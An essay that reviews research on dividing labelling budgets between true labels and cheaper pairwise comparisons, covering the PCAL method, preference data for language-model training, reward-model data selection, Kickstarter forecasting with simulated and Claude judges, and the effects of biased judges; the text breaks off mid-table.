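In PCAL, a developer has a large set of items that two AI models have already labelled for free. These AI labels may be biased. For each item, the developer can pay 1 unit to ask a person which AI label is closer to the truth, pay ρ units for the true label, or buy nothing. In content moderation, for example, a moderator could glance at a post to say which of two risk scores is more accurate, or investigate it fully. A true label also provides the comparison, because the developer can see which AI label is closer to it.

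The goal is to estimate a number that describes all the items, such as their average risk or a regression coefficient. PCAL has four steps:

1. **Estimate the variance.** The developer starts with a pilot set of items that have true labels. Half of the pilot trains models to predict what a true label would contribute to the estimate, both with and without a comparison. The other half shows how the variance of the final estimate would depend on what the developer buys.
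2. **Choose the purchase probabilities.** Each item gets a probability of receiving a true label, a comparison only, or nothing. PCAL chooses the probabilities that minimise the variance while keeping the expected cost within the budget.
3. **Buy.** The developer draws at random for each item, using those probabilities.
4. **Estimate.** An item that had a 10% chance of receiving a true label counts ten times, to represent similar items without one. The comparisons and AI labels then help to cancel some of the random error.

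A simpler version of PCAL uses the same probabilities for every item.

### Why some true labels are necessary

Suppose the developer wants the average of the true labels. The free information predicts each one with some error. Let G be the part of the error variance that a comparison removes, and R the part that remains. For the simpler version, the variance formula from Dong and colleagues reduces to

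n · variance = R/a + G/b + constant,

where n is the number of items, a is the share with a true label, and b is the share with either a true label or a comparison. The constant doesn't depend on what the developer buys.

As a approaches zero, R/a grows without limit, however many comparisons the developer buys. Suppose the AI models estimate a car's price at $36,000 and $38,000. A manager would pick $38,000 whether the true price was $38,500 or $60,000. If both models' estimates are consistently too low, comparisons can't show by how much.

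This result depends on the two options staying where the AI models set them. In Cao and Bayati's search, the algorithm can keep moving the options towards the true value, so a judge can locate it precisely without new labels. In PCAL, the judge answers only one question about each item.

The formula contains a, the share of items with true labels, but the number of true labels, n·a, is what matters, because dividing R/a by n gives R/(n·a). A developer with a million items could label 0.1% of them and still have 1,000 true labels.

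### When comparisons are worth buying

Dong and colleagues prove that the best split includes comparisons if

ρ > (G + R)/G.

If the free information leaves an error variance of 100 and a comparison removes 40 of it, a label has to cost more than 2.5 times as much as a comparison. Minimising the variance also gives the best number of comparisons per label:

√((ρ − 1) · G/R) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to G = 40 and R = 60. The last column, which omits the constant, shows how much less money the developer needs for the same accuracy than if they bought only labels. Both cases use the free AI labels.

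| Price of a label (ρ) | Comparisons per label | Share of money spent on labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 89% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 87% | 13% |
| 100 | 7.1 | 93% | 30% |

Most of the budget should go to labels, whatever comparisons cost. Even free comparisons would save at most 40%, because 60% of the variance would still have to be reduced with labels.

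The variance a comparison removes depends on where the midpoint between the two AI labels lies. If the prediction errors are normal and the midpoint is at the centre of their distribution, a correct answer removes 64% of the variance. If the midpoint is two standard deviations from the centre, the answer is usually predictable and removes only 13%. In that case, comparisons are worth buying only if a label costs at least 7.6 times as much as a comparison.

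These figures are for a judge who never makes a mistake, as Dong and colleagues assume. The next table extends the calculation to judges who are equally accurate on every item, with the midpoint at the centre. A label no longer determines such a judge's answer, so ρ must include the price of a comparison for each labelled item.

| Judge's accuracy | Variance removed | Minimum price ratio (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
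| 100% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 41% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 16% | 6.3 |
| 60% | 2.5% | 39 |

In the Airbnb study, workers took about as long to compare two listings as to estimate a price. Comparisons would hardly be worth buying in PCAL if they cost about as much as labels. They make more sense when the true label requires something expensive, such as a full investigation or a laboratory test.

### Why PCAL is no worse than buying only labels

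With enough items and a large enough pilot, PCAL's estimate has no higher variance than an estimate from randomly bought labels alone. PCAL's options include buying no comparisons, so it should buy them only when they reduce the variance.

A second safeguard protects against bad predictions from the models trained in the first step. PCAL multiplies the correction from comparisons and AI labels by a factor estimated from the data. If the correction is unrelated to the errors in the labelled items, the factor approaches zero and the estimate relies on the true labels alone.

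However, the guarantee doesn't include the cost of the pilot. PCAL also leaves the pilot's labels out of the final estimate, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge loses information. A developer who has to buy the pilot might do better to spend that money on labels and use all of them.

### Tests on simulated data and politeness scores

Dong and colleagues first simulated 20,000 items with five features and estimated one regression coefficient. Labels cost 5, 10 or 20 times as much as comparisons. PCAL produced substantially shorter 90% confidence intervals than buying only labels, and about 90% of the intervals contained the true coefficient, as they should.

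The simulated comparisons revealed more than a real judge would know. The label noise had a standard deviation of 16, and the AI labels varied much less, so learning whether a label was above or below the AI labels' midpoint mostly revealed whether its noise was positive or negative. A real manager, for example, may know what buyers generally pay for a car, but not whether a particular buyer got a discount.

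The second test used 5,512 online requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. Five people had scored the politeness of each request from 1 to 25, and their average score served as the true label. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the AI labels. The researchers wanted to measure how politeness relates to hedging, the use of phrases such as "I think" or "possibly". The pilot contained 1,000 requests and the second stage 2,000. They repeated the experiment 100 times.

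PCAL again gave the shortest confidence intervals, followed by its simpler version. Both gave clearly shorter intervals than buying only labels. About 90% of the intervals contained the value calculated from the full dataset.

In this experiment, Dong and colleagues calculated each comparison of the AI labels from the human scores instead of asking a person, so the answers were always correct. They also set the price of a label at 20 to 200 times that of a comparison, though a score averaged over five people would more plausibly cost about five times as much as one person's answer. The test therefore shows what PCAL can achieve with perfect, very cheap comparisons, but not whether real ones would save money.

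The pilot was also large relative to the experiment. It had 1,000 labels, and the second-stage budget could buy at most 2,000.

### Written examples and preference pairs for language models

Developers training a language model face a similar choice between written examples and preference pairs. A written example is a prompt with a good response, and serves as a label. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which is better.

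Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, compared ways of dividing a budget between written examples and preference pairs. They did more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and solving school maths problems. Each run trained a model first on the written examples and then on the preference pairs, mainly with direct preference optimisation. The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and written examples made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the total.

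With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on written examples worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to favour preference pairs. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% written did as well as 20,000 with 75% written.

Training on preference pairs alone worked badly, especially in maths. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. The untrained model often answered a maths problem with a single word or phrase. Direct preference optimisation penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which discourages it from learning to reason step by step. Using written examples for a tenth or less of the data largely solved the problem and improved performance on maths by 15% to 20%. Weakening the penalty helped only slightly.

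These results assume that both kinds of data cost the same. For the maths task, GPT-4o produced written examples for $0.0023 each and preference pairs for $0.0011. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a preference. They recalculated the results for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Once the model had seen some written examples, preference pairs were usually the better purchase, except when the budget was small or a pair cost much more than a written example.

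In the PCAL calculation, by contrast, about 90% of the money went to labels, probably because every true label there helps to measure an error that comparisons can't reveal. A written example instead shows a model how to respond, and once the model has learned the format, preference pairs can teach it which responses are better.

The evidence has several limits. In maths, even the best split gave only a modest improvement over written examples alone. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers, so its preferences affected those results. Raghavendra and colleagues kept all the models under 10 billion parameters so that training would cost little compared with collecting data, which isn't the case for much larger models.

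### Training on forum votes first

A developer who can afford only a few human comparisons can start with a cheap substitute. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes training a preference model on forum votes, treating the comment with more upvotes as the better one, and on pairs made from Wikipedia edits that someone later reversed.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this on a much larger scale in *WorldPM*, training reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. In an earlier test with 800,000 pairs from each site, Stack Exchange votes had given better results than votes from Reddit or Quora. Votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics forum alone worked nearly as well as votes from the whole site.

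They then tuned the models on one of three preference datasets and compared them with models that had not been trained on the votes. The table averages the gains over the 18 tests that measured the reward models directly.

| Tuning data | Number of pairs | Gain from votes, 7B model | Gain from votes, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
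| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |

The votes helped most when there was little tuning data. After training on votes, the models tuned on 7,000 pairs scored almost two points higher on average than models tuned on 100,000 pairs without votes, but they didn't beat the models tuned on 800,000 pairs. The datasets differ in quality, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of quantity.

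*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists UltraFeedback among the datasets built with automatic methods, although Wang and colleagues describe all three datasets as human preferences. The HelpSteer2 pairs come from human helpfulness scores, not direct choices between two responses. The experiment therefore shows that votes can reduce the amount of tuning data needed, but it provides little evidence about the value of direct human comparisons.

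Before any tuning, models trained on more votes became better at spotting flawed responses, and the largest also improved on questions with a correct answer, but the models didn't get better at predicting subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Training on more votes made the models less inclined to favour long answers, which some of the people and AI systems in the tests still preferred. Votes from one community can't replace comparisons by the people whose preferences matter.

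### Steering a machine-labelled pool with human checks

To train Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. More than 99% of these pairs contained machine-generated prompts or responses. Liu and colleagues kept 26 million pairs after a two-stage selection process.

The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round, people checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled a larger one. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and used the human-checked pairs to find its mistakes. They then looked for pairs like the ones it got wrong to label in the next round. They also gave the language models similar human-checked pairs as examples.

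The second stage needed no more human work. The researchers trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs, then filtered the remaining millions of pairs using this model, the main reward model and language-model judges.

The best 8-billion-parameter model trained on these 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs also beat that larger model, whereas adding 12 million unselected pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement.

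Human checking made a large difference. In tests on the first round, selection by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and selection by people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models human-checked examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved without them. A separate test varied the help that people received:

| Information available to the annotators | Average score |
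|---|---|
| No new human checks (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus machine-written notes on what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

People who saw only the responses improved the model by 0.4 points. This gain could be chance, because Liu and colleagues had found differences of up to 0.6 points between the sets of pairs that the three groups labelled. People who could look up facts and check code improved the model more. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to buy fewer comparisons from people who can make these checks than many quick ones.

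The 0.1-point gain from machine selection is probably out of date. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time on the whole pool, and language models have improved considerably since.

Fewer than 20 people produced about 2,000 to 3,000 human-checked pairs a week over roughly nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in total. Each pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70, so the total cost was roughly $8,000 to $80,000. Some of the researchers also checked pairs without pay, so another team might have to spend more.

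Liu and colleagues plan a $50,000 budget, assuming prices of $0.50 per human-checked pair, $0.05 per machine-labelled pair guided by human examples, and $0.01 per automatically filtered pair. They suggest buying 50,000 human-checked pairs for $25,000, then 500,000 machine-labelled pairs and several million filtered ones. But the machine-labelled pairs alone would use up the remaining $25,000. Buying only 250,000 of them would leave enough for 1.25 million filtered pairs.

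Even the corrected plan is only a starting point, because Liu and colleagues didn't test different ways of dividing the same budget. They found that human checks were worth paying for, but didn't determine how many to buy. They suggest stopping when another million pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points.

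## What happened when the method was tried on crowdfunding forecasts?

Comparisons made Cao and Bayati's crowdfunding forecasts more accurate when labels were very scarce, but the advantage was gone by about 250 queries. All the judges were computer models, and the experiment's budget left out most of what it would cost to get their answers from people.

On Kickstarter, people ask the public to fund a product, game or film, and they receive the money only if pledges reach a stated goal by a deadline. For a later version of their work, Cao and Bayati collected 71,023 campaigns launched between January 2024 and April 2026. They used 56,818 for training and kept 14,205 for testing. The value to predict was the natural logarithm of the funding ratio, which is the money pledged divided by the goal. A campaign that exactly reaches its goal scores 0, and one that raises twice its goal scores 0.69.

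Each campaign had 9,828 features. About 7,000 of these represented words in its title and short description, and 2,299 represented combinations of category and country. The rest were details of the listing, such as the goal and duration, and market figures for the launch date, such as share prices and exchange rates.

Cao and Bayati left out campaigns that raised less than 1% of their goal or more than 100 times their goal. Nobody can identify these campaigns at launch, and the ones that raise less than 1% may be common. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) followed 30 live technology projects on Kickstarter, six of which raised less than 1% of their goal.

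### Ten comparisons in place of ten labels

The experiment compared two methods with the same number of queries. One used all its queries for labels and fitted Lasso to them. The other used 90% for labels and 10% for comparisons, so 100 queries gave it 90 labels and 10 comparisons. Cao and Bayati repeated this 30 times with different random campaigns.

The main experiment simulated the judge using a separate Lasso model, which Cao and Bayati call the "belief", trained on all 56,818 training campaigns. The belief had an R² of 0.459 on the test campaigns. For each comparison, two versions of the model being corrected made predictions for the same eight campaigns. The judge picked the version whose predictions had the smaller mean squared distance from the belief's, with random errors set by the judge noise γ.

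The second stage used a simplified form of the bisection search. It chose a direction, a fixed pattern of changes to the selected coefficients, and searched for the best distance to move along it, between −0.6 and 0.6. It updated the distribution after each answer. The budget was too small for the repeated test, which can need ten or more answers to a single question, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this experiment.

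| Total queries | R², labels only | R², with comparisons (γ = 0.25) | R², with comparisons (γ = 0.01) | Labels replaced by one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 6 |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.120 | 1.8 |
| 250 | 0.149 | 0.151 | 0.149 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0.249 | 0.233 | 0.234 | 0.2 |

The last column is calculated from the results for γ = 0.01. With 90 labels and 10 comparisons, R² was 0.062, the same as with 150 labels alone, so adding the ten comparisons raised R² as much as adding 60 labels. The values in the other rows are interpolated between the label-only results.

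The gain at 100 queries is too large to be chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.047 to 0.094, so one comparison replaced between four and nine labels. From 200 queries on, the intervals include zero, so the small loss at 500 could be chance.

Even where the gain was clear, the resulting model was weak. Its R² of 0.062 means that its typical error was only 3% smaller than from guessing the average every time. The label-only model was also easy to beat. A developer with 100 labels would probably not start with 9,828 features. A model with a few obvious features might have done better, especially if they included the funding goal, which is part of the funding ratio itself.

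### Why the advantage disappeared

Giving up a tenth of the labels lowered R² by about the same amount at every budget, between 0.01 and 0.02 by interpolation. The comparisons helped less as the budget grew, adding about 0.085 to the first-stage model's R² at 100 queries, 0.02 at 250 and almost nothing at 500.

The judge still had knowledge to add, since its belief had an R² of 0.459, far above the 0.249 of the best label-only model. A more likely explanation is that the search was too coarse to make small corrections. It had 10 comparisons for about 30 selected coefficients at the smallest budget, and 50 for about 67 at the largest. With less than one comparison per coefficient, it could find roughly which way to move but not how far.

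With an update weight of 0.7, as in the earlier example, one answer about a direction moves the median by 0.17, whatever the size of the error. A move of that size in the right direction cuts an error of 0.30 to 0.13 but raises an error of 0.02 to 0.15. Large errors are common after 90 labels and rarer after 450, so these coarse steps help less as the number of labels grows.

Lasso's feature selection also limited the search. With 90 labels, Lasso kept about 30 of the 9,828 features, some of them probably irrelevant. The search could adjust only those, even though the judge's belief drew on all the features.

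The LNCA condition doesn't predict the crossover, although Cao and Bayati present the crossover as a demonstration of it. This judge compares squared errors, which gives κ = 1, and at that value the condition doesn't depend on precision. If κ were lower, comparisons should become more attractive as the estimates get more precise, which is the opposite of what happened. The condition becomes stricter as more features matter, but going from 30 selected features to 67 would only about halve the LNCA ratio, whereas the number of labels each comparison replaced fell by a factor of about 30.

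### Why a much noisier judge did almost as well

Raising the judge noise from 0.01 to 0.25 reduced the gain at 100 queries only from 0.071 to 0.069. Cao and Bayati attribute the small drop to how the method chose campaigns. For each comparison, it randomly sampled 200 campaigns from a pool of 4,000 and showed the judge the eight whose predictions would change most along the current direction.

The effect follows from the judge's formula. Let r be the distance from the midpoint to the best move, Δ the distance between the two options, and A the average squared change in a campaign's prediction per unit of movement. The difference in mean squared error between the options is then

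gap = 2 · Δ · A · r.

The experiment used Δ = 0.2. If r is 0.3 and the predictions change by 0.5 per unit, A is 0.25 and the gap is 0.03, so a judge with γ = 0.25 picks the better option only 53% of the time. If the predictions change by 2 per unit, A is 4 and the gap is 0.48, and the same judge is right 87% of the time. Because A depends on the square of the change, choosing campaigns whose predictions change a lot per unit can offset a lot of judge noise.

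The simulated judge's beliefs are as precise for unusual campaigns as for typical ones. A person may be less sure about unusual campaigns, and the most sensitive campaigns are likely to be unusual.

### A test against direct preference optimisation

Cao and Bayati also tested whether direct preference optimisation (DPO), the chatbot-training method mentioned earlier, could make equally good use of the comparisons. For a linear model and a judge who compares squared errors, the DPO step reduces to a logistic regression with a penalty for moving away from the first-stage model's predictions.

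The active search and DPO started from the same first-stage model and had the same number of comparisons. The active search chose each question based on earlier answers, while DPO drew its questions at random around the first-stage model and fitted all the answers together. A third version ran DPO on the questions and answers from the active search. The table gives R² for the judge with γ = 0.25.

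| Total queries | Labels only | Active search | DPO, own questions | DPO, active search's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.060 | −0.022 | 0.038 |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.055 | 0.069 |
| 200 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| 250 | 0.149 | 0.151 | 0.106 | 0.071 |
| 300 | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.140 | 0.124 |
| 500 | 0.249 | 0.233 | 0.200 | 0.171 |

With its own questions, DPO did worse than labels alone at every budget. Cao and Bayati say this is because most of these questions concerned directions in which the first-stage model was already accurate. In those questions, the two options were about equally good, so the answers were close to random and mainly added noise.

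With the active search's questions, DPO beat labels alone at 100 and 150 queries but not at larger budgets. From 200 queries on, it did worse with these questions than with its own. Each of the search's questions covers one direction, which suits a method that then changes the model only in that direction. DPO adjusts every selected coefficient at once, and questions about a few directions don't provide enough information for that. In the electric-vehicle example, if each car's range score equaled its charging score, the answers would give information only about the sum of the two coefficients. In a batch fit, the penalty would then determine how the correction was divided between them. At the smallest budgets, the first-stage model was so poor that even a badly divided correction helped.

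The results for γ = 0.01 follow the same pattern, although DPO with its own questions came closer to labels alone.

At 250 queries, the first-stage model had 225 labels and an R² of about 0.13, estimated by interpolation. DPO lowered this to 0.106 with its own questions and 0.071 with the others. DPO probably could have done better with a stronger penalty, which would have kept the model closer to its starting point. Cao and Bayati fixed the penalty at a value that gave stable results, and say that the choice made no qualitative difference.

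DPO can also use selected questions instead of random ones. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) cites two methods for choosing questions for DPO, and *ActiveDPO* (2025) proposes another. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) plans a batch of questions in advance using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for learning the most from a limited number of measurements. A batch planned this way could cover all the coefficients, which the active search's questions didn't. The experiment shows that the active search beats randomly chosen questions, but not that it beats DPO with well-chosen ones.

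### Language models as judges

Cao and Bayati then replaced the simulated judge with three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each comparison was a single request covering eight campaigns. The request gave each campaign's name, description, category, country, goal and launch date, and two predicted funding ratios in random order. It also included a few campaigns with known results. The language model chose the better prediction for each of the eight, and the majority of these choices decided the comparison, with ties broken at random.

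To make the choices easier, Cao and Bayati tripled the distance between the two options, so that one predicted ratio was 2.5 to 4 times the other. The table shows the label-only method's average R² over ten repetitions and the change in R² when each judge's comparisons were added. The label-only results differ slightly from the earlier ones because there were fewer repetitions.

| Total queries | R², labels only | Difference with Haiku | Difference with Sonnet | Difference with Opus |
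|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.019 | +0.063 | +0.086 | +0.084 |
| 150 | 0.038 | +0.046 | +0.064 | +0.054 |
| 200 | 0.102 | +0.006 | +0.009 | +0.012 |
| 250 | 0.136 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.007 |
| 300 | 0.176 | −0.025 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| 500 | 0.249 | −0.141 | −0.037 | −0.057 |

At 100 queries, each of the three judges beat labels alone in nine of the ten repetitions. At 500, none did so more than once. Labels alone became the better choice at about the same number of queries as with the simulated judge, but beyond that point the judges lost by much more.

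Haiku's answers agreed with the campaigns' actual results 59% of the time at 100 queries, but only 52% at 300 and above. Its accuracy fell because a better first-stage model makes the questions harder, and the theory assumes this loss of accuracy near the truth. Sonnet was right 61% to 69% of the time and Opus 64% to 70%. These figures understate the judges' skill because a campaign's result depends partly on luck, so even a perfect forecaster would sometimes pick the prediction that turned out worse.

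Taking a majority helps an accurate judge much more than one who is nearly guessing. If the eight answers were independent, a judge who is right 65% of the time on each campaign would get 80% of comparisons right. A judge who is right 59% of the time would get 69% right, and one who is right 52% of the time would get 54% right. The answers probably aren't independent, since one model gives all eight in the same reply, so the benefit is likely to be smaller.

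Haiku's loss at 500 queries was far larger than having fewer labels would explain. The first-stage model, trained on 450 labels, had an R² of about 0.23, and Haiku's 50 comparisons lowered it to 0.109. Sonnet and Opus also made the model worse. The simplified search moves the coefficients after every answer, even if the judge is guessing. The full algorithm's repeated test would usually prevent this, but it needs many more answers than this budget allowed.

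Language models released since may be better judges than the three tested. The results may also overstate the ability of those three. The models were given the campaigns' names, and some campaigns date from early 2024, so the training data may have included the outcomes. Csaszar and colleagues avoided this problem in their own study by using projects launched after the models' training data ended and removing the names.

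### What a query would cost

Cao and Bayati call their accounting conservative because it counts a comparison the same as a label, though a comparison usually costs less. However, each comparison covers eight campaigns. The language models gave eight answers per query, so with 100 queries they made 80 judgements in exchange for 10 labels. Treating these costs as equal assumes that judging one campaign costs an eighth as much as a label.

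The results favour comparisons over labels if each request costs the same, but the advantage would mostly disappear if judging each campaign in a comparison cost as much as a label. At 100 queries, each of Sonnet's comparisons replaced about eight labels, or one label per campaign judged. At 150 queries, each replaced about four, or half a label per campaign. With the simulated judge, comparisons never replaced more than three-quarters of a label per campaign.

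For a language model, the cost per request is the more sensible measure, because eight short answers cost little more than one. A person would have to read eight listings and weigh sixteen predictions, so the cost per judgement is probably more accurate in that case. If labels are expensive, as when each one requires a laboratory test, even a comparison that replaces only half a label could be worth buying.

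The budget also leaves out the 56,818 labels that the simulated judge learned from. Cao and Bayati treat this knowledge as the experience an expert already has. That is reasonable if such an expert exists, but the experiment only measures how well ten answers can transfer the knowledge to a model with 90 labels, not whether anyone has it. In this case nobody would need to consult the expert, since Kickstarter results are public and a developer could train on all of them.

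A judge with that much knowledge could also state its forecasts directly. Ten queries about eight campaigns each would give 80 forecasts to use as extra labels, and the simulated judge's forecasts would contain none of the luck that affects real results. People may be poor at naming such numbers, but language models ordered items better when they gave numbers in the studies described earlier, so this alternative is worth testing.

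### How well people judge Kickstarter projects

No person served as a judge in any version of this experiment. The closest evidence on human judges comes from Csaszar and colleagues, who showed 346 managers pairs of live projects and asked which would raise more money. Each manager made three comparisons for $7.50 and a chance of a bonus. The ranking built from their answers put 56% of pairs in the right order, which is not clearly better than chance. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects and ordered between 52% and 67% of pairs correctly. The best language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79%, while the Claude models were near the bottom of those tested.

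The managers did better at spotting big successes. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the most accurate investor's top five.

These people compared projects, not predictions for a single project, so their accuracy doesn't carry over directly to Cao and Bayati's method. If managers were right 56% of the time when choosing between predictions, they would be about as accurate as Haiku, whose answers helped at 100 queries but not at 250. At the managers' rate of $2.50 per comparison, each query would cost $20 if it covered eight campaigns.

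## What happens when the judges share a bias?

If the judges share a mistaken belief about the true value, the bisection search converges on the value they believe in and assigns it high confidence. Collecting more answers cancels random errors but not a shared error, which shifts every tally in the same direction.

### A confident search for the wrong value

The earlier search was for a coefficient of 0.3, with options 0.2 apart and judge noise of 0.1. If all the judges believe the value is 0.5, they tend to pick whichever option is closer to 0.5, with the same random errors as before.

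| Median | Chance of "up", unbiased judges | Chance of "up", biased judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.286 | 57% | 88% |
| 0.490 | 12% | 55% |

With a required precision of 0.05, unbiased judges most likely end the search at 0.286. Biased judges move the search past 0.286 after about 18 answers, and the next median is 0.490. They are nearly undecided there, so the tally most likely reaches the cap of 301 and the algorithm returns 0.490, after about 340 answers in total. The undecided tally shows that the median is close to what the judges believe, but not that it is close to the truth.

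The guarantee from Cao and Bayati assumes that the option with the higher utility always lies on the same side of the midpoint as the truth. With biased judges, this fails for every midpoint between the truth and their belief. The proof still works if the judges' value replaces the true one:

P(|θ̂ − (θ* + b)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where b is the shared bias. With b = 0.2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of landing between 0.45 and 0.55. A finer precision only brings it closer to 0.5.

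Biases that differ from person to person do less harm, provided each question goes to new people. A judge who makes no random errors picks the upper option exactly when their own belief is above the midpoint. The search therefore converges on the median belief, where the answers split evenly. This median equals the true value if beliefs are scattered evenly around it.

### Why an added bias term cancels

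Cao and Bayati remark that their model can include human bias through an extra term, β:

perceived utility = u + β + random error.

Each person can have a different β but adds the same β to both options, so it cancels in the comparison. A mistaken belief about the truth changes u itself, because the judge measures each option's distance from θ* + b instead of θ*.

A bias term does matter if it differs between the options. Suppose a manager leans towards the higher of two prices, as if its error were $1,000 smaller. If the manager judges by absolute error, the utility gap between the prices is twice the distance from their midpoint to the true price, so the search settles $500 too high. If the lean exceeds the distance between the options, the manager favours the higher price at every midpoint, and the search moves to the top of its range.

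A preference for whichever option comes first is easier to handle, because showing the options in random order turns it into random error. Cao and Bayati did this with their language-model judges.

### When labels overtake biased comparisons

Unbiased labels eventually beat biased comparisons. Cao and Bayati don't calculate when, but an estimate follows from the Lasso error rate behind the LNCA condition, σ√(s · log d / n) for n labels. Let b now be the distance between the judges' coefficients and the true ones. However many comparisons the developer buys, the error stays near b. The label-only error falls below b after roughly

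σ² · s · log d / b²

labels, ignoring constants. With label noise of 5, 10 relevant features out of 1,000 and a bias of 0.5, that is about 6,900 labels. The last column of the table leaves out log d, to allow for refitting by least squares.

| Bias b | Labels needed, Lasso | Labels needed, after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 6,900 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 170,000 | 25,000 |

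The bias here is the square root of the summed squared errors in the coefficients. If each of the ten coefficients is off by 0.5, the bias is 1.58, and with Lasso, labels work better than comparisons once there are more than about 690 labels.

When κ is below 1, the LNCA condition gives comparisons an advantage at fine precision. A shared bias also limits this advantage, because biased judges can't reach a precision much finer than b.

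For a single value, we can include the judge noise as well. After n answers used efficiently, the squared error is about γ²/n + b² with comparisons and σ²/n with labels. Labels are better once n exceeds

(σ² − γ²) / b².

If the managers share a bias of $1,000, and label noise is still $5,000 and judge noise $2,000, labels become the better choice after 21 answers.

These calculations assume unbiased labels, but the Airbnb workers' price estimates were biased. When both sources are biased, the one with the smaller bias gives more accurate estimates once there is enough data.

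### What guarantees for noisy preferences leave out

Several methods for training language models on preferences have guarantees that hold even when some answers are wrong. Im and Li (2025; journal version 2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study direct preference optimisation and two related methods under two kinds of noise. In the first, every recorded preference has the same chance of being flipped, called the flip rate. In the second, answers become uncertain near ties, following the logistic formula as in judge noise.

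In their model, prompts fall into two groups, and the right response for one group is the wrong response for the other. The features that a language model computes for each prompt cluster around one direction per group. Write a for how tightly they cluster and N for the number of comparisons. If the two directions are far enough apart and training stops early, the trained model makes almost no mistakes on new prompts as long as

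flip rate ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + a)/a) · √(ln N / N),

where C is a constant. With a = 1 and C = 1, training tolerates a flip rate of 25% with 1,000 comparisons and 41% with 10,000. Looser clusters or more flips require more data. Going from 10% to 40% flips multiplies the number of comparisons needed by at least 16, ignoring logarithms. The results for uncertainty near ties are the same apart from a small correction.

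Im and Li tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements with 0% to 50% of the preferences flipped. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the set whose two groups were further apart in the model's features (18.3 versus 5.1). They suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-resistant method if it is small.

Both kinds of noise leave the right answer more likely than the wrong one for every pair, which excludes a shared bias. Im and Li expect the theorem to cover unequal flip rates too, with the average in place of the common rate. That can't hold in general if the flips are concentrated in one group. Suppose judges are always right about the first group and wrong 80% of the time about the second. The average flip rate is 40%, which 10,000 comparisons should tolerate. But most of the recorded answers for the second group are wrong, so the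 model learns the wrong response for that group. (The exception is when the two groups' features point in strongly opposite directions, because the first group's answers then settle both.)

### Cues that sway comparisons more than ratings

Judges can also share a preference for features that are irrelevant to the question. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that comparing two answers side by side can make this worse. They asked four open language models to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons, but when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the order changed in only 9% of cases.

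Some of these switches may have been close calls where any rewording would have changed the judgement, and a more confident style may be a real improvement for some readers. A second test is less open to these objections because judges had to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, which a program could check. When both answers followed every instruction, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, but judges who compared the answers called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though ties were allowed. When an answer that broke one or two instructions was made to sound more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while the separate scores hardly changed.

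Comparing still has advantages when nobody is trying to mislead the judge. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested language-model judges on 319 pairs in which the worse answer looked good but ignored the instructions, and on 1,131 ordinary pairs. It also tested a remedy called PRePair, in which the judge analyses each answer alone before comparing them. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people.

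| Judge | Misleading pairs: scores | Misleading pairs: comparing | Misleading pairs: PRePair | Ordinary pairs: scores | Ordinary pairs: comparing | Ordinary pairs: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
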